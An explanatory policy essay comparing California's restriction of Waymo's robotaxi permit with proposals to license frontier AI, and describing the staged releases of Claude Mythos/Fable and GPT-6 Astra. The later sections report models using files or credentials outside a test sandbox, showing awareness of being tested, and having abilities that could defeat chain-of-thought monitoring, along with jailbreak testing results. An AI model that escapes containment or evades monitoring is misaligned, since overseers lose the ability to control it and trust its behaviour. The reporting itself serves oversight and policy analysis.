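Under section 228.22 of the California DMV's rules, the department can restrict a deployment permit when a problem does not require full suspension or revocation. It can cut the fleet, area or hours, or remove a road type or weather condition from the operational design domain. It can also combine these restrictions or impose others that the section does not list.

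For most violations, the DMV must give 30 days' written notice. A company that asks for a hearing within ten days of receiving the order gets one before the order takes effect. But if the DMV finds an "imminent hazard," as it did with Waymo, it can restrict the permit immediately and hold the hearing afterwards.

Section 228.26 gives a company five days to request a hearing on an immediate order, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. The request does not pause the order. If Waymo received its order on November 11, its deadline to request a hearing was November 16, the day before the public learned of the restriction. The DMV holds the hearing itself, as it does after refusing an application, so the company does not get an independent judge at this stage.

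Before it lifts the restriction, the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their approved domain. This covers more than the fault that led to the recall, and the rules set no numerical target.

Waymo's own numbers allow a rough estimate of how much driving it would take to show that new software had reduced incidents. Eleven incidents in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9 is about one every 3.6 days. By the rule of three, if the fleet drove on freeways as much as before, 11 days without an incident would give 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all. Showing a tenfold reduction would take about 110 incident-free days. A test fleet that drove a tenth as many freeway miles would need about 110 incident-free days to show any improvement.

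This calculation assumes the incidents were independent, but three happened on one day, so the test should run longer than calculated. Simulations and drives through staged closures could provide evidence faster, if the staged closures resemble the ones the cars mishandled. Waymo had also believed in June that it had found and fixed the cause, so the DMV has good reason to ask for results from real closures as well as an explanation of the new software.

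### Whether the DMV could have gone further

The California DMV had stronger powers than the one it used. Under section 228.24, it can immediately suspend or revoke a permit because of an imminent hazard. It could also have used its power over cars under an open federal recall.

| Power | What it affects | Was it available against Waymo? |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate restriction for an imminent hazard | Part of the service | Yes, and the DMV used it |
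| Immediate suspension for an imminent hazard | The whole permit | Probably, if the DMV thought a freeway ban was not enough |
| Immediate suspension for an open recall | The recalled cars | Uncertain on November 11, but probably for the whole fleet from November 19 |

On November 11, the DMV would have had difficulty treating the June recall as open, because Waymo had installed the remedy in every affected car by June 29. Section 228.24 does not specify whether a recall reopens when the remedy fails. Another recall, over flooded roads, might have qualified. That spring, NHTSA described the final remedy for the flooding recall as still under development, although Waymo had already installed an interim update. If the final remedy was still unfinished in November, the DMV could have suspended the cars covered by that recall.

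It became clearer on November 19 that the DMV could have stopped Waymo's entire driverless service in California, because the new freeway recall had no final remedy and apparently covered every Waymo car. Limiting a suspension to recalled cars matters when a fault affects one model year of an ordinary car, but a single recall can cover every vehicle in a robotaxi fleet that shares its software.

A full suspension would have been hard to justify on the freeway fault alone, since Waymo had already taken its cars off freeways. Using the power routinely would also give companies a reason to delay a recall until they had finished the fix, which is a good argument for leaving the choice to the DMV. Nothing suggests that Waymo delayed its hand-signal recall for this reason, though it filed the recall after completing the update. AutoSpies attributes that timing partly to talks between Waymo and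 NHTSA about how robotaxis should respond to officers.

### Partial restriction or full suspension

A partial restriction is much less disruptive than a suspension. Waymo could keep providing more than half a million trips a week across its markets, while Californians lost only the faster routes. The smaller disruption makes it easier for a regulator to act on early evidence. The DMV suspended Cruise after one of its cars dragged a woman along a street, but it restricted Waymo before any of the autumn entries injured a construction worker.

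The DMV could have acted even earlier, because its new rules were already in force on May 18. An order that day would have required Waymo to show the department its evidence before returning to freeways. The DMV might have found the same weakness in the fix, or accepted the data and let the cars return anyway.

A partial restriction works only if the regulator can separate the dangerous part of a service from the rest. Freeways are easy to separate because they are mapped and anyone can see whether a Waymo is on one. Construction zones are much harder to separate because they move, and the cars did not reliably recognize them, so an order to avoid only closed lanes would have depended on the ability that had failed. Waymo tried something similar on November 6, when it reduced its cars' exposure to closures, but three cars entered a closure three days later. The DMV therefore had to restrict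 a larger area than the fault required.

Even this larger restriction may not address the whole problem. Surface streets have roadworks too, although traffic there is usually slower. The hand-signal crash happened at an intersection, and NHTSA opened a query in November into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of those violations came after Waymo said it had deployed a fix, according to The Straits Times. If these incidents share a cause, such as difficulty with temporary instructions that override the normal rules of the road, closing the freeways prevents only the incidents that would happen there. The order also moves trips onto surface streets, where there are more pedestrians.

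The California Teamsters wanted the state to go further and revoke Waymo's license, citing a "growing list of red flags," according to SlashGear. SlashGear links the demand to earlier events, including a car that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, so it may not have been a reaction to the freeway order. Infobae reports that transport unions and road workers' associations renewed their warnings, arguing that eye contact with a driver often prevents accidents near maintenance crews. Their argument supports keeping driverless cars away from roadworks on any street.

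The case that the order was excessive rests mostly on Waymo's safety record. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents," and it claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes with injuries, according to Potter. The Los Angeles Times found in federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although the number of its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew. But Waymo did not publicly attack the order. It said it was working with the DMV and told Engadget that the recalls were "standard steps" (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

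As in Cruise's case, a good overall safety record is weak evidence about a particular fault, and closed freeway lanes account for a tiny share of Waymo's driving. The eleven entries without a collision are also too few to show that the risk is low. If one entry in five led to a collision, Waymo would have had about a 9% chance of completing all eleven without one. Workers on foot have little protection from a car at freeway speed, so the DMV was right not to wait for an injury. The safety record is a better argument against suspending the surface-street service, which the DMV allowed to continue.

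### Restricting part of an AI model's service

A regulator of frontier AI could restrict a hosted model in three similar ways:

- Switching off a tool would stop the model from, for example, running code or making payments, while leaving it able to answer questions. This is the closest equivalent to a freeway ban, because the developer's servers can refuse every request to use the tool.
- Switching off a capability would mean blocking a type of work, such as finding security flaws in software. The developer has to recognize the forbidden requests, and people may disguise them or divide them into harmless-looking parts.
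- Removing a class of users would close one access tier, perhaps the general public, while vetted partners kept access. This depends on knowing who the users are and stopping them from sharing accounts.

Each of these restrictions works only if the developer controls the running model and can reliably recognize what it has to block, so none can work on open-weight models. If a safety filter misses some dangerous biology questions, an order to block only the dangerous ones will fail in the same cases. The regulator might have to close a larger part of the service that is easier to identify, such as all advanced biology work or all access by unvetted users. This would also stop legitimate research, just as the freeway order stopped trips that would never have encountered a construction zone.

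Some faults, such as a tendency to deceive users or pursue goals they did not set, would affect every use of a model. Switching off one tool may limit the damage but would not remove the fault. A regulator would need to decide whether the remaining service is safe enough to continue, and might have to suspend the whole model.

An AI order would also need to cover testing and internal use, just as the DMV's order covered both of Waymo's driverless permits. Otherwise a developer could remove a dangerous tool from its public product while thousands of copies of the model inside the company kept using it. Customers can connect some models to their own tools, so the order would also have to make the developer block those connections.

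## Proposals to license frontier AI

The main proposals to license frontier AI date from 2023 and 2024. They borrow from the regulation of aircraft, drugs and nuclear power, and they differ over what a developer would need permission to do.

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues suggested that governments could require a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to develop one. The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not every author necessarily endorsed every claim. On September 7, 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley outlined a proposed federal law that would license AI companies. Congress had not enacted it a year later, according to AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023).

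*Certified Safe* (2024) adapted the Federal Aviation Administration's process for certifying aircraft designs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described how a duty to notify the government of large training runs could gradually become a duty to get its approval.

| Proposal | What needs permission | Main evidence | Who decides | How permission can end |
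|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Wide deployment of a model, and possibly its development | Compliance with safety standards | A government regulator, not named | The developer stops meeting the standards |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Developing advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses | Company programs for testing, risk management, data governance and incident reports | A new independent oversight body | Not specified |
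| *Certified Safe* | Training a model, then deploying it | Forecasts of its abilities, then experiments on the finished model | A hypothetical Federal AI Administration | The regulator can pause training, and deployment is legal only under set conditions |
| Belfield | Eventually, training a model and releasing it | A risk assessment, then independent tests | National regulators | Regulators can halt training and limit access to advanced chips |

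### The case for approval in advance

Anderljung and colleagues also considered a supervisory authority that could fine developers and publicize their violations. They described a license as more preventive, because such an authority acts only after a developer has broken the rules. They gave three reasons why frontier models may need special regulation: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected, developers struggle to control how people use a widely deployed model, and models can spread quickly to people who avoid the safeguards. All three make a penalty after the fact less useful; a fine cannot, for example, retrieve a stolen copy of a model.

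Drug regulation offers a historical parallel. In 1937, an American company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. It contained a poison used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The following year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it, as *Certified Safe* recounts.

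The company had run tests, but none that would have detected the poison, which is a good argument for letting an outsider decide which tests are necessary. The parallel with AI is weaker because an outsider might not know which tests to require. A medical laboratory found the poison once it looked for it, but an AI regulator might not have a reliable test for the danger it most wants to prevent.

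*Certified Safe* also cites American commercial aviation, which by its count had two deaths between 2010 and 2024 despite more than ten million flights a year. Pilots, maintenance crews and air traffic controllers contributed to that record too, so it does not show how much of the safety came from certifying aircraft designs.

Requiring approval in advance also gives a company a reason to share what it knows. The DMV can withhold approval of a robotaxi application until the company supplies the missing data, and *Certified Safe* predicts that an AI regulator would benefit in the same way. Under an ordinary reporting law, the developer can continue its work while officials argue with it over information.

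Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licensing for the riskiest AI activities, and only where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seem inadequate. They thought licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive. Their case for licensing therefore depends on how dangerous models have become since then, and a regulator would have to keep reassessing the danger.

### Companies, training runs and releases

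The Blumenthal–Hawley framework appears to describe a developer license. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office requires companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models" to register with the oversight body and maintain certain safety programs. But Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* praised it for "issuing licenses for advanced general-purpose AI models like GPT-4," which suggests that models would be licensed too. A final law would have to specify whether the license covers the developer or each model, because a developer license might let a company release its next model without a new application.

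Anderljung and colleagues first considered a license to release a model, which they compared to the approval a drug needs before sale. They wrote that it might not be enough, because someone could steal a model before its release, a developer might use it internally or show it to paid testers, and some developers might never release their most capable model. A license to develop models could require good security and a risk assessment before each new training run.

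Robotaxi regulation starts later than licensing of AI development would. California requires no permit to design a self-driving car or test it on a closed course, because the public is not exposed until the car reaches a public road. With a frontier model, the point at which the public is exposed is less clear. A model that can break into other computers or help someone build a weapon may be dangerous even while only the developer's staff can use it, so the case for regulating development is stronger for frontier models than for cars.

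Two of the designs use the amount of computing to decide which training runs to regulate. *Certified Safe* would require approval for any model whose developer plans to train it with more than 10^26 floating point operations (arithmetic steps). When the proposal appeared in 2024, no existing model exceeded that threshold. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. GPT-4 would therefore not have needed approval under *Certified Safe*, although OpenAI would have needed a license for it under the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, which names it as an example.

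Belfield favors a threshold based on computing power because officials can apply it before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. He accepts that his scheme would be much less compelling if better methods let developers build equally capable models with far less computing power.

Licensing development is also limited by national jurisdiction. Koonin argues that dozens of countries pursue frontier AI and that no jurisdiction can control on its own what capabilities exist. He sees fewer obstacles to regulating how people use AI. Licensing releases partly avoids the problem, because a country could still decide which models companies may offer to its residents even if it could not prevent a foreign company from training them.

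### What a developer would have to show

The Blumenthal–Hawley framework requires license applicants to have certain programs but does not set a result that their models must achieve. The oversight body could audit applicants, but auditors would need to know whether to check that a testing program exists or that its results are good enough.

Anderljung and colleagues link the evidence more closely to the decision. Under their minimum standards, a developer would test its model for dangerous capabilities and for how well people can control it, and outside experts would also examine it. The results would determine whether the developer could release the model freely, only with safeguards, or not at all. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable, as the DMV does when it judges whether a robotaxi poses an "unreasonable" risk.

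*Certified Safe* sets out the evidence in the most detail. A developer would first apply for authorization to train a model, describing its design and data, the training schedule, and data center security. The application would also forecast what the model will be able to do at several checkpoints, which are copies saved partway through training that the developer can test.

The developer has a reason to forecast accurately. If it overestimates the model's abilities, it must pay for safety and security measures it does not need. If it underestimates them, the regulator may examine the developer more closely or pause the training.

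While the model trains, the regulator and developer would write a certification basis, a list of everything the developer must demonstrate before deployment. The idea comes from the FAA, whose requirements can be specific. For example, an airplane with two engines must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% along part of its takeoff path. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual designs, and the Airbus A380, the largest passenger aircraft, had 32. After training, the AI developer would run an agreed experiment for each requirement, and the regulator would check the results.

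Writing the list of requirements during training uses months when the regulator would otherwise be waiting. However, the model is still unfinished then, and its checkpoints may not reveal an ability that appears late in training. The regulator would therefore need the power to add requirements after training, even if this delayed the release.

*Certified Safe* proposes that every requirement be specific and testable, and that the whole list be complete enough to establish that the model is ready. These aims can conflict, because a complete list would be long and no test is perfectly accurate. Suppose there were 50 requirements, and each test wrongly failed a compliant model 2% of the time. If the errors were independent, a model that met every requirement would have a 36% chance of passing all 50 tests. The regulator could allow retests, but that would also help unsafe models pass. A model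 with a 10% chance of passing a test by luck would have a 27% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

Aircraft engineers can reduce testing errors because they understand what makes a plane climb. An AI test may give different results when someone rewords the question, so a regulator would need to know each test's error rate before making a release depend on that test.

### How a developer would lose permission

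The Blumenthal–Hawley framework does not specify how a company would lose its license. The oversight body, and perhaps state attorneys general, could enforce the law, and people harmed by AI could sue. But a company would not know which violations put its license at risk, whether it would get a hearing, or whether the body could restrict part of its service. California's robotaxi rules cover all three points, so they would be a useful source for anyone drafting a law from the framework.

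Under the scheme from Anderljung and colleagues, a developer would keep its deployment license only while it met the safety standards. They note that regulators can already revoke banks' licenses. Their standards require a developer to repeat its risk assessment and update its safeguards if someone discovers an important new capability after release. This could give a regulator an option short of revocation, like the DMV's operational restriction.

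*Certified Safe* would let the regulator intervene during training, before there is a product to withdraw. For example, if a model matched the best existing systems a third of the way through training and was likely to improve much further, a board of officials and independent experts could order the developer to stop. The board would have to act on incomplete evidence, since the model might never become as capable as expected, and a pause could leave expensive computers idle. But waiting until the end of training would give thieves a more valuable model to steal.

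Belfield would use access to computer chips to make developers comply. A government could refuse to let a company accumulate the large number of advanced chips needed for frontier training unless the company accepted oversight. This is a strong sanction against a company planning its next model, but it is less effective against an existing model, which the company could keep running on the chips it has. A regulator would therefore still need direct power to restrict or suspend a service.

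### What had become law by late 2026

California moved away from approving models and toward approving auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 813 on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The law lets a state agency designate "independent verification organizations," auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems.

An early version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general authorize private organizations to certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that no longer qualified (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer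 Protection, the commission would have written standards for complying with state law and separate standards for systems that substantially exceeded those minimum requirements.

The final law, SB 813, contains neither the certificates nor the commission. It does not require anyone to undergo an audit "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" an AI system in California. An audit may count as evidence in a lawsuit, but it does not decide the case. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who sponsored the bill, calls the system a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

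SB 813 creates a revocable permission for auditors rather than developers. To be designated, an auditor must apply, demonstrate its competence and disclose its methods. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to write the criteria and the procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. Those procedures must take into account misrepresentations, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. An auditor could therefore lose its designation for misleading the state about a model, but SB 813 would not prevent the developer from continuing to offer that model.

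Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405 the same day. According to CIO Dive, the law creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Illinois also has an audit law, SB 315. An auditor's report on a developer's work can supply evidence for a license, but the licensing authority decides whether the work may proceed.

MLex (2026) reported on September 10 that federal legislation remained stalled while Newsom and major AI companies pressed Congress for national standards. The White House accord of September 29, 2026, was voluntary, so it did not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

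In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and for safety cases before frontier training runs. Belfield had described a similar duty two years earlier and treated it as a step toward approval. A safety case requirement becomes a license only when an authority can reject the case and prevent the training from starting.

### Licensing without an agreed standard

Licensing requires someone to decide what is safe enough. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether governments could make licensing, disclosure, registration and auditing work. Stanford HAI's summary of it, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, argues that licensing may be infeasible because it needs a dedicated agency and clear criteria for eligibility or testing, which could take months or years to establish. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University,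 similarly said of the Blumenthal–Hawley framework that lawmakers need to define the key elements of a license before they can license companies properly.

Supporters of licensing largely accept that the standards were missing. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had a comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities, and warned that rules written too early could lock in poor practices. They wanted governments to invest in tests and standards first.

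*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators begin before a standard is finished. They would start with broad principles, such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure, and closely supervise how each developer applies them. They would add specific rules as they learned more. The paper shares two authors with the 2023 paper and partly develops the same proposal.

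Their approach assumes that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices but lack the right incentives to adopt them. It also assumes that a regulator can judge whether a company's practices are adequate before it can write detailed rules. They acknowledge that more specific rules might be better if that is wrong.

The DMV has approved robotaxis without an agreed standard, so licensing is possible without one, although decisions are harder to predict and check. That problem would be worse for AI, because many of its possible harms have no human benchmark.

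A cautious first license could therefore combine a general safety test with a few specific rules on matters officials already understand, such as security and access for outside testers. Schuett and colleagues allow for this combination. A developer would know some of what it had to do, and the regulator could still refuse a model that passed every listed test but showed an alarming new ability.

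### Large developers and new competitors

Licensing could protect existing companies from competition. Stanford HAI warns that licensing may burden smaller organizations disproportionately, impede useful safety research and leave a few rich companies with more power over the market. It adds that many of these concerns also apply to the alternatives of registration, disclosure and auditing.

*Certified Safe* lists the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic among the public supporters of approval regulation. They may support it because they take the risks seriously, because it would hold back smaller competitors, or both. Anderljung and colleagues cite two American polls that found 52% and 70% support for government approval of AI systems, so the idea appealed to more than just the companies that might profit from it.

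Belfield answers that a computing threshold would exempt almost everyone. He expected only five to ten of the largest companies to conduct frontier training runs, each of which would soon cost billions of dollars. A safety review would cost a small fraction of that. Small companies and university researchers would stay below the threshold, and Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller developers that do need a license.

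This is a good answer as long as dangerous abilities require enormous amounts of computing power, but developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. *Certified Safe* notes that the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters, performed worse than a model from late 2023 with only 7 billion. If a regulator left its threshold unchanged, small developers might eventually build dangerous models without a license, but lowering it would impose the costs that Stanford HAI describes on more of them. The regulator would face this choice again each time training became more efficient.

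A license could also help new companies by requiring more evidence as use of a model increased. A new developer could then start with a small group of customers and pay for further testing out of its revenue. California's robotaxi permits only partly work this way, since Alder has to complete the same 100,000 miles of testing whether it plans to run 20 cars or 2,000. A regulator could not relax the rules for small developers on every risk, because even a few copies of a small developer's model might be enough to help a criminal make a weapon.

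### Regulators without the expertise

A regulator that understands less than the companies it oversees may approve whatever they recommend. Anderljung and colleagues link this lack of knowledge to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry instead of the public. They suggest relying on independent experts, hearing from many interest groups, moving officials between roles, and making them wait before taking jobs with the companies they regulated. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework also calls for strong conflict-of-interest rules.

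Some of these protections could make hiring harder. Many people who know how to test a frontier model work for a developer, and an engineer may be less willing to join the government for two years if she cannot return to her old field afterward. Higher pay or hiring researchers from universities could help, but neither would give the agency a former employee's knowledge of a company's internal systems.

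A regulator could rely partly on outside reviewers. *Certified Safe* would put independent machine-learning experts on the board that approves each training run and release. Belfield expects specialist government institutes and other independent organizations to test models before a regulator decides on their release. California's new auditors might eventually do such testing too, and AB 1405's registry would help a regulator find them.

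Reviewers still depend on honest data. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that a developer could falsify its results, secretly use a model inside the company, or deploy a different model from the one the regulator approved. It recommends stronger whistleblower protections. An expert who sees only the developer's summary may be no better at detecting such deception than the DMV was after the Cruise crash. Reviewers would therefore need access to the model and the original test records.

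Who hires the reviewers also matters. SB 813 lets an auditor accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses if the payment does not depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again may still avoid displeasing its client. San Francisco's transportation authority proposed a better arrangement for robotaxi safety cases, in which the company would pay for the review but the DMV would choose the reviewer. An AI license could use the same rule.

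## The staged release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Developers have staged releases without a license since at least 2019. That year OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time, in four sizes over nine months. OpenAI worried that people would use the largest version to produce fake news and spam, so in February it released only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August. OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

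Each stage gave outsiders time to study a weaker model before a stronger one appeared. But OpenAI published the weights every time, so although it could have canceled the next stage, it could not have withdrawn a model it had already released. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish the weights of their strongest models, so they could stage a release by changing who could use the model and what it would do for those users.

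### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave a group of technology and security companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, its most advanced model at the time, but did not release it to the public. The company was concerned that the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year (Nolan, 2026).

The program, Project Glasswing, began with eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They used the model for defensive work, such as scanning their own code for security flaws. Access was by invitation only, according to Anthropic documentation quoted by WaveSpeed.

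The partners soon found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic consulted the partners, the security industry and the US government, then announced on June 2 that it would add about 150 organizations, each of which had to meet security conditions.

A robotaxi company uses its first stage to collect evidence about its cars, whereas Anthropic mainly wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers had comparable models. The flaws that partners found are good evidence that the head start was useful, but they do not show how safe the model would be if it were released to the public.

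Anthropic describes its criteria for general release only in broad terms. In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for the Mythos models, the company explains that the models are skilled enough in cybersecurity and biology for people to misuse them in cyberattacks or to create dangerous weapons. It gives no test score below which it would have released Mythos Preview to everyone, and cites no threshold from its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic chose the partners and decided when to add more.

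### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic changed the safeguards around the model to offer the same level of capability to the public. It named the public version Claude Fable and kept the name Mythos for the version restricted to vetted organizations. Fable 5.1, which became generally available on September 1, and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*. Fable declines risky requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or passes them to another Claude model, while Mythos has looser safeguards for approved defenders and researchers.

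Anthropic kept this arrangement for version 5.2, announced on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If someone asks Fable 5.2 to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), an automated classifier blocks the request and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Fable also blocks most biology research requests and passes them to Opus 5. The restrictions make little difference to some other work, such as a benchmark of scientific research tasks on which Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%.

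Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean that most of the extra blocks had been false alarms. Anthropic needed no outside approval to make this change, whereas a California robotaxi company needs the DMV's approval to lift a restriction such as a ban on driving in heavy rain.

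Organizations apply for Mythos 5.2 through one program for security teams and another for life scientists. By default, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Companies with an enterprise subscription can also use Mythos without joining the security program, but only inside a product called Claude Security. Instead of vetting these users, Anthropic limits them to the product's tasks, which are scanning code for flaws and tracking whether they have been fixed.

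Three outside organizations tested the underlying model before the November release: METR, Frontier Design and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic ran its own tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios. The rate for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already given to vetted partners, was 39%.

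This is a large improvement, but both 5.2 versions expressed suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behavior in ordinary use harder to predict.

### The Critical threshold for cybersecurity

OpenAI linked the release of GPT-6 Astra to a published threshold. Under its Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, the company assesses models in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. It requires stronger safeguards for a model that reaches the High level, and stronger ones again at Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

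- find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help; or
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to several days of internal tests and expert opinion. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent that takes actions on its own. It also promised that government agencies and selected safety organizations would test Astra.

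OpenAI later introduced Astra to its own staff in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models had to pass an alignment evaluation before internal use, and their use was restricted for a period before they became more widely available as coding agents.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded on September 1 that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into exploits, but it may have memorized some of the flaws from its training data. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

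OpenAI's experts then gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating system's core. They supervised it but could not suggest ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had built a working attack on the browser. The experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

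Irregular, an outside security lab, also tested Astra on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model rated High, solved 34. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on the targets with the strongest protections.

This result leaves some doubt about whether Astra had met the Critical threshold. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems without giving a number, and OpenAI's detailed public evidence covers one browser and one operating system. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell short, but it cautiously chose the rating that required more safeguards.

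### The decision to release Astra

OpenAI could still release Astra after it met the threshold, but the company first had to add safeguards and judge whether they reduced the risk enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were sufficient. Both used an internal report that OpenAI published only in summary, partly because the full version could help attackers.

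In the published results, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test excluded the filters that OpenAI uses in its products. Four private companies attacked the filtered system and found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and it added protections against them.

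OpenAI did not publish a score that Astra's safeguards had to reach. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. That standard leaves about as much room for judgment as the DMV's "unreasonable risk," but OpenAI, unlike a robotaxi company, judges its own application.

AISI also tested Astra before release, but on a narrower question. Developers look for signs of misbehavior in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. AISI examined whether Astra had abilities that could defeat this monitoring. Astra followed instructions about how to write its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It could also solve much harder math problems without writing any reasoning.

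AISI concluded that these abilities could help Astra evade monitoring. AISI had limited time, could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and made no claim about whether monitoring would work overall. OpenAI published the warning and released the model anyway.

On September 3, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra to "a limited set of organizations" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*). Paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow "over the coming days." The first organizations joined through Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity program, and began with the full set of safeguards.

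### Wider access under Daybreak

OpenAI had divided Daybreak into two tiers on August 10. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders, for work such as reviewing code and testing patches. Daybreak Red gives access to specialized models for authorized attacks on test systems and advanced research on flaws. Applicants for either tier must verify their identity and make legal statements about how they will use the models. From September 1, individuals also had to protect their accounts with physical security keys.

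In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit with standard safeguards and 92% with the reduced safeguards of Daybreak Blue. Defenders use these exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced requests, which included bypassing logins and chaining exploits together.

OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first and to Daybreak Blue users afterward. By November 30, it had done this only in part. According to OpenAI's help page on Daybreak, Blue users got fewer refusals from Astra only if their organization also had Red approval. Other Blue users had the same safeguards as the public.

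On November 17, OpenAI released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), both reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra was the company's first public model at the High level in AI self-improvement. Even so, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that subscribers to several ChatGPT plans could use both models on the first day.

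OpenAI therefore dropped the brief partner stage for ordinary use, eleven weeks after the first Astra release. It could reasonably have relied on what it had learned from running similar safeguards since September. At the same time, it restricted the dangerous functions more tightly. To get fewer refusals from either model, an organization now needed Red approval and had to switch it on for each request.

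The table shows the main tiers in late November 2026, along with the original tier for Mythos Preview.

| Access tier | Users | Capabilities | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, from April | About 50 invited organizations, then about 150 more | Finding flaws in important software | Invitation, defensive purpose, security conditions |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The public | General work, without exploit writing or most biology research | Classifiers that send blocked requests to another model |
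| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security teams and life scientists | The same model, with advanced cybersecurity or biology | Verification and, by default, 30 days of stored data |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | ChatGPT subscribers and API customers | General work, including secure code review and patching | Refusals, misuse filters and monitoring |
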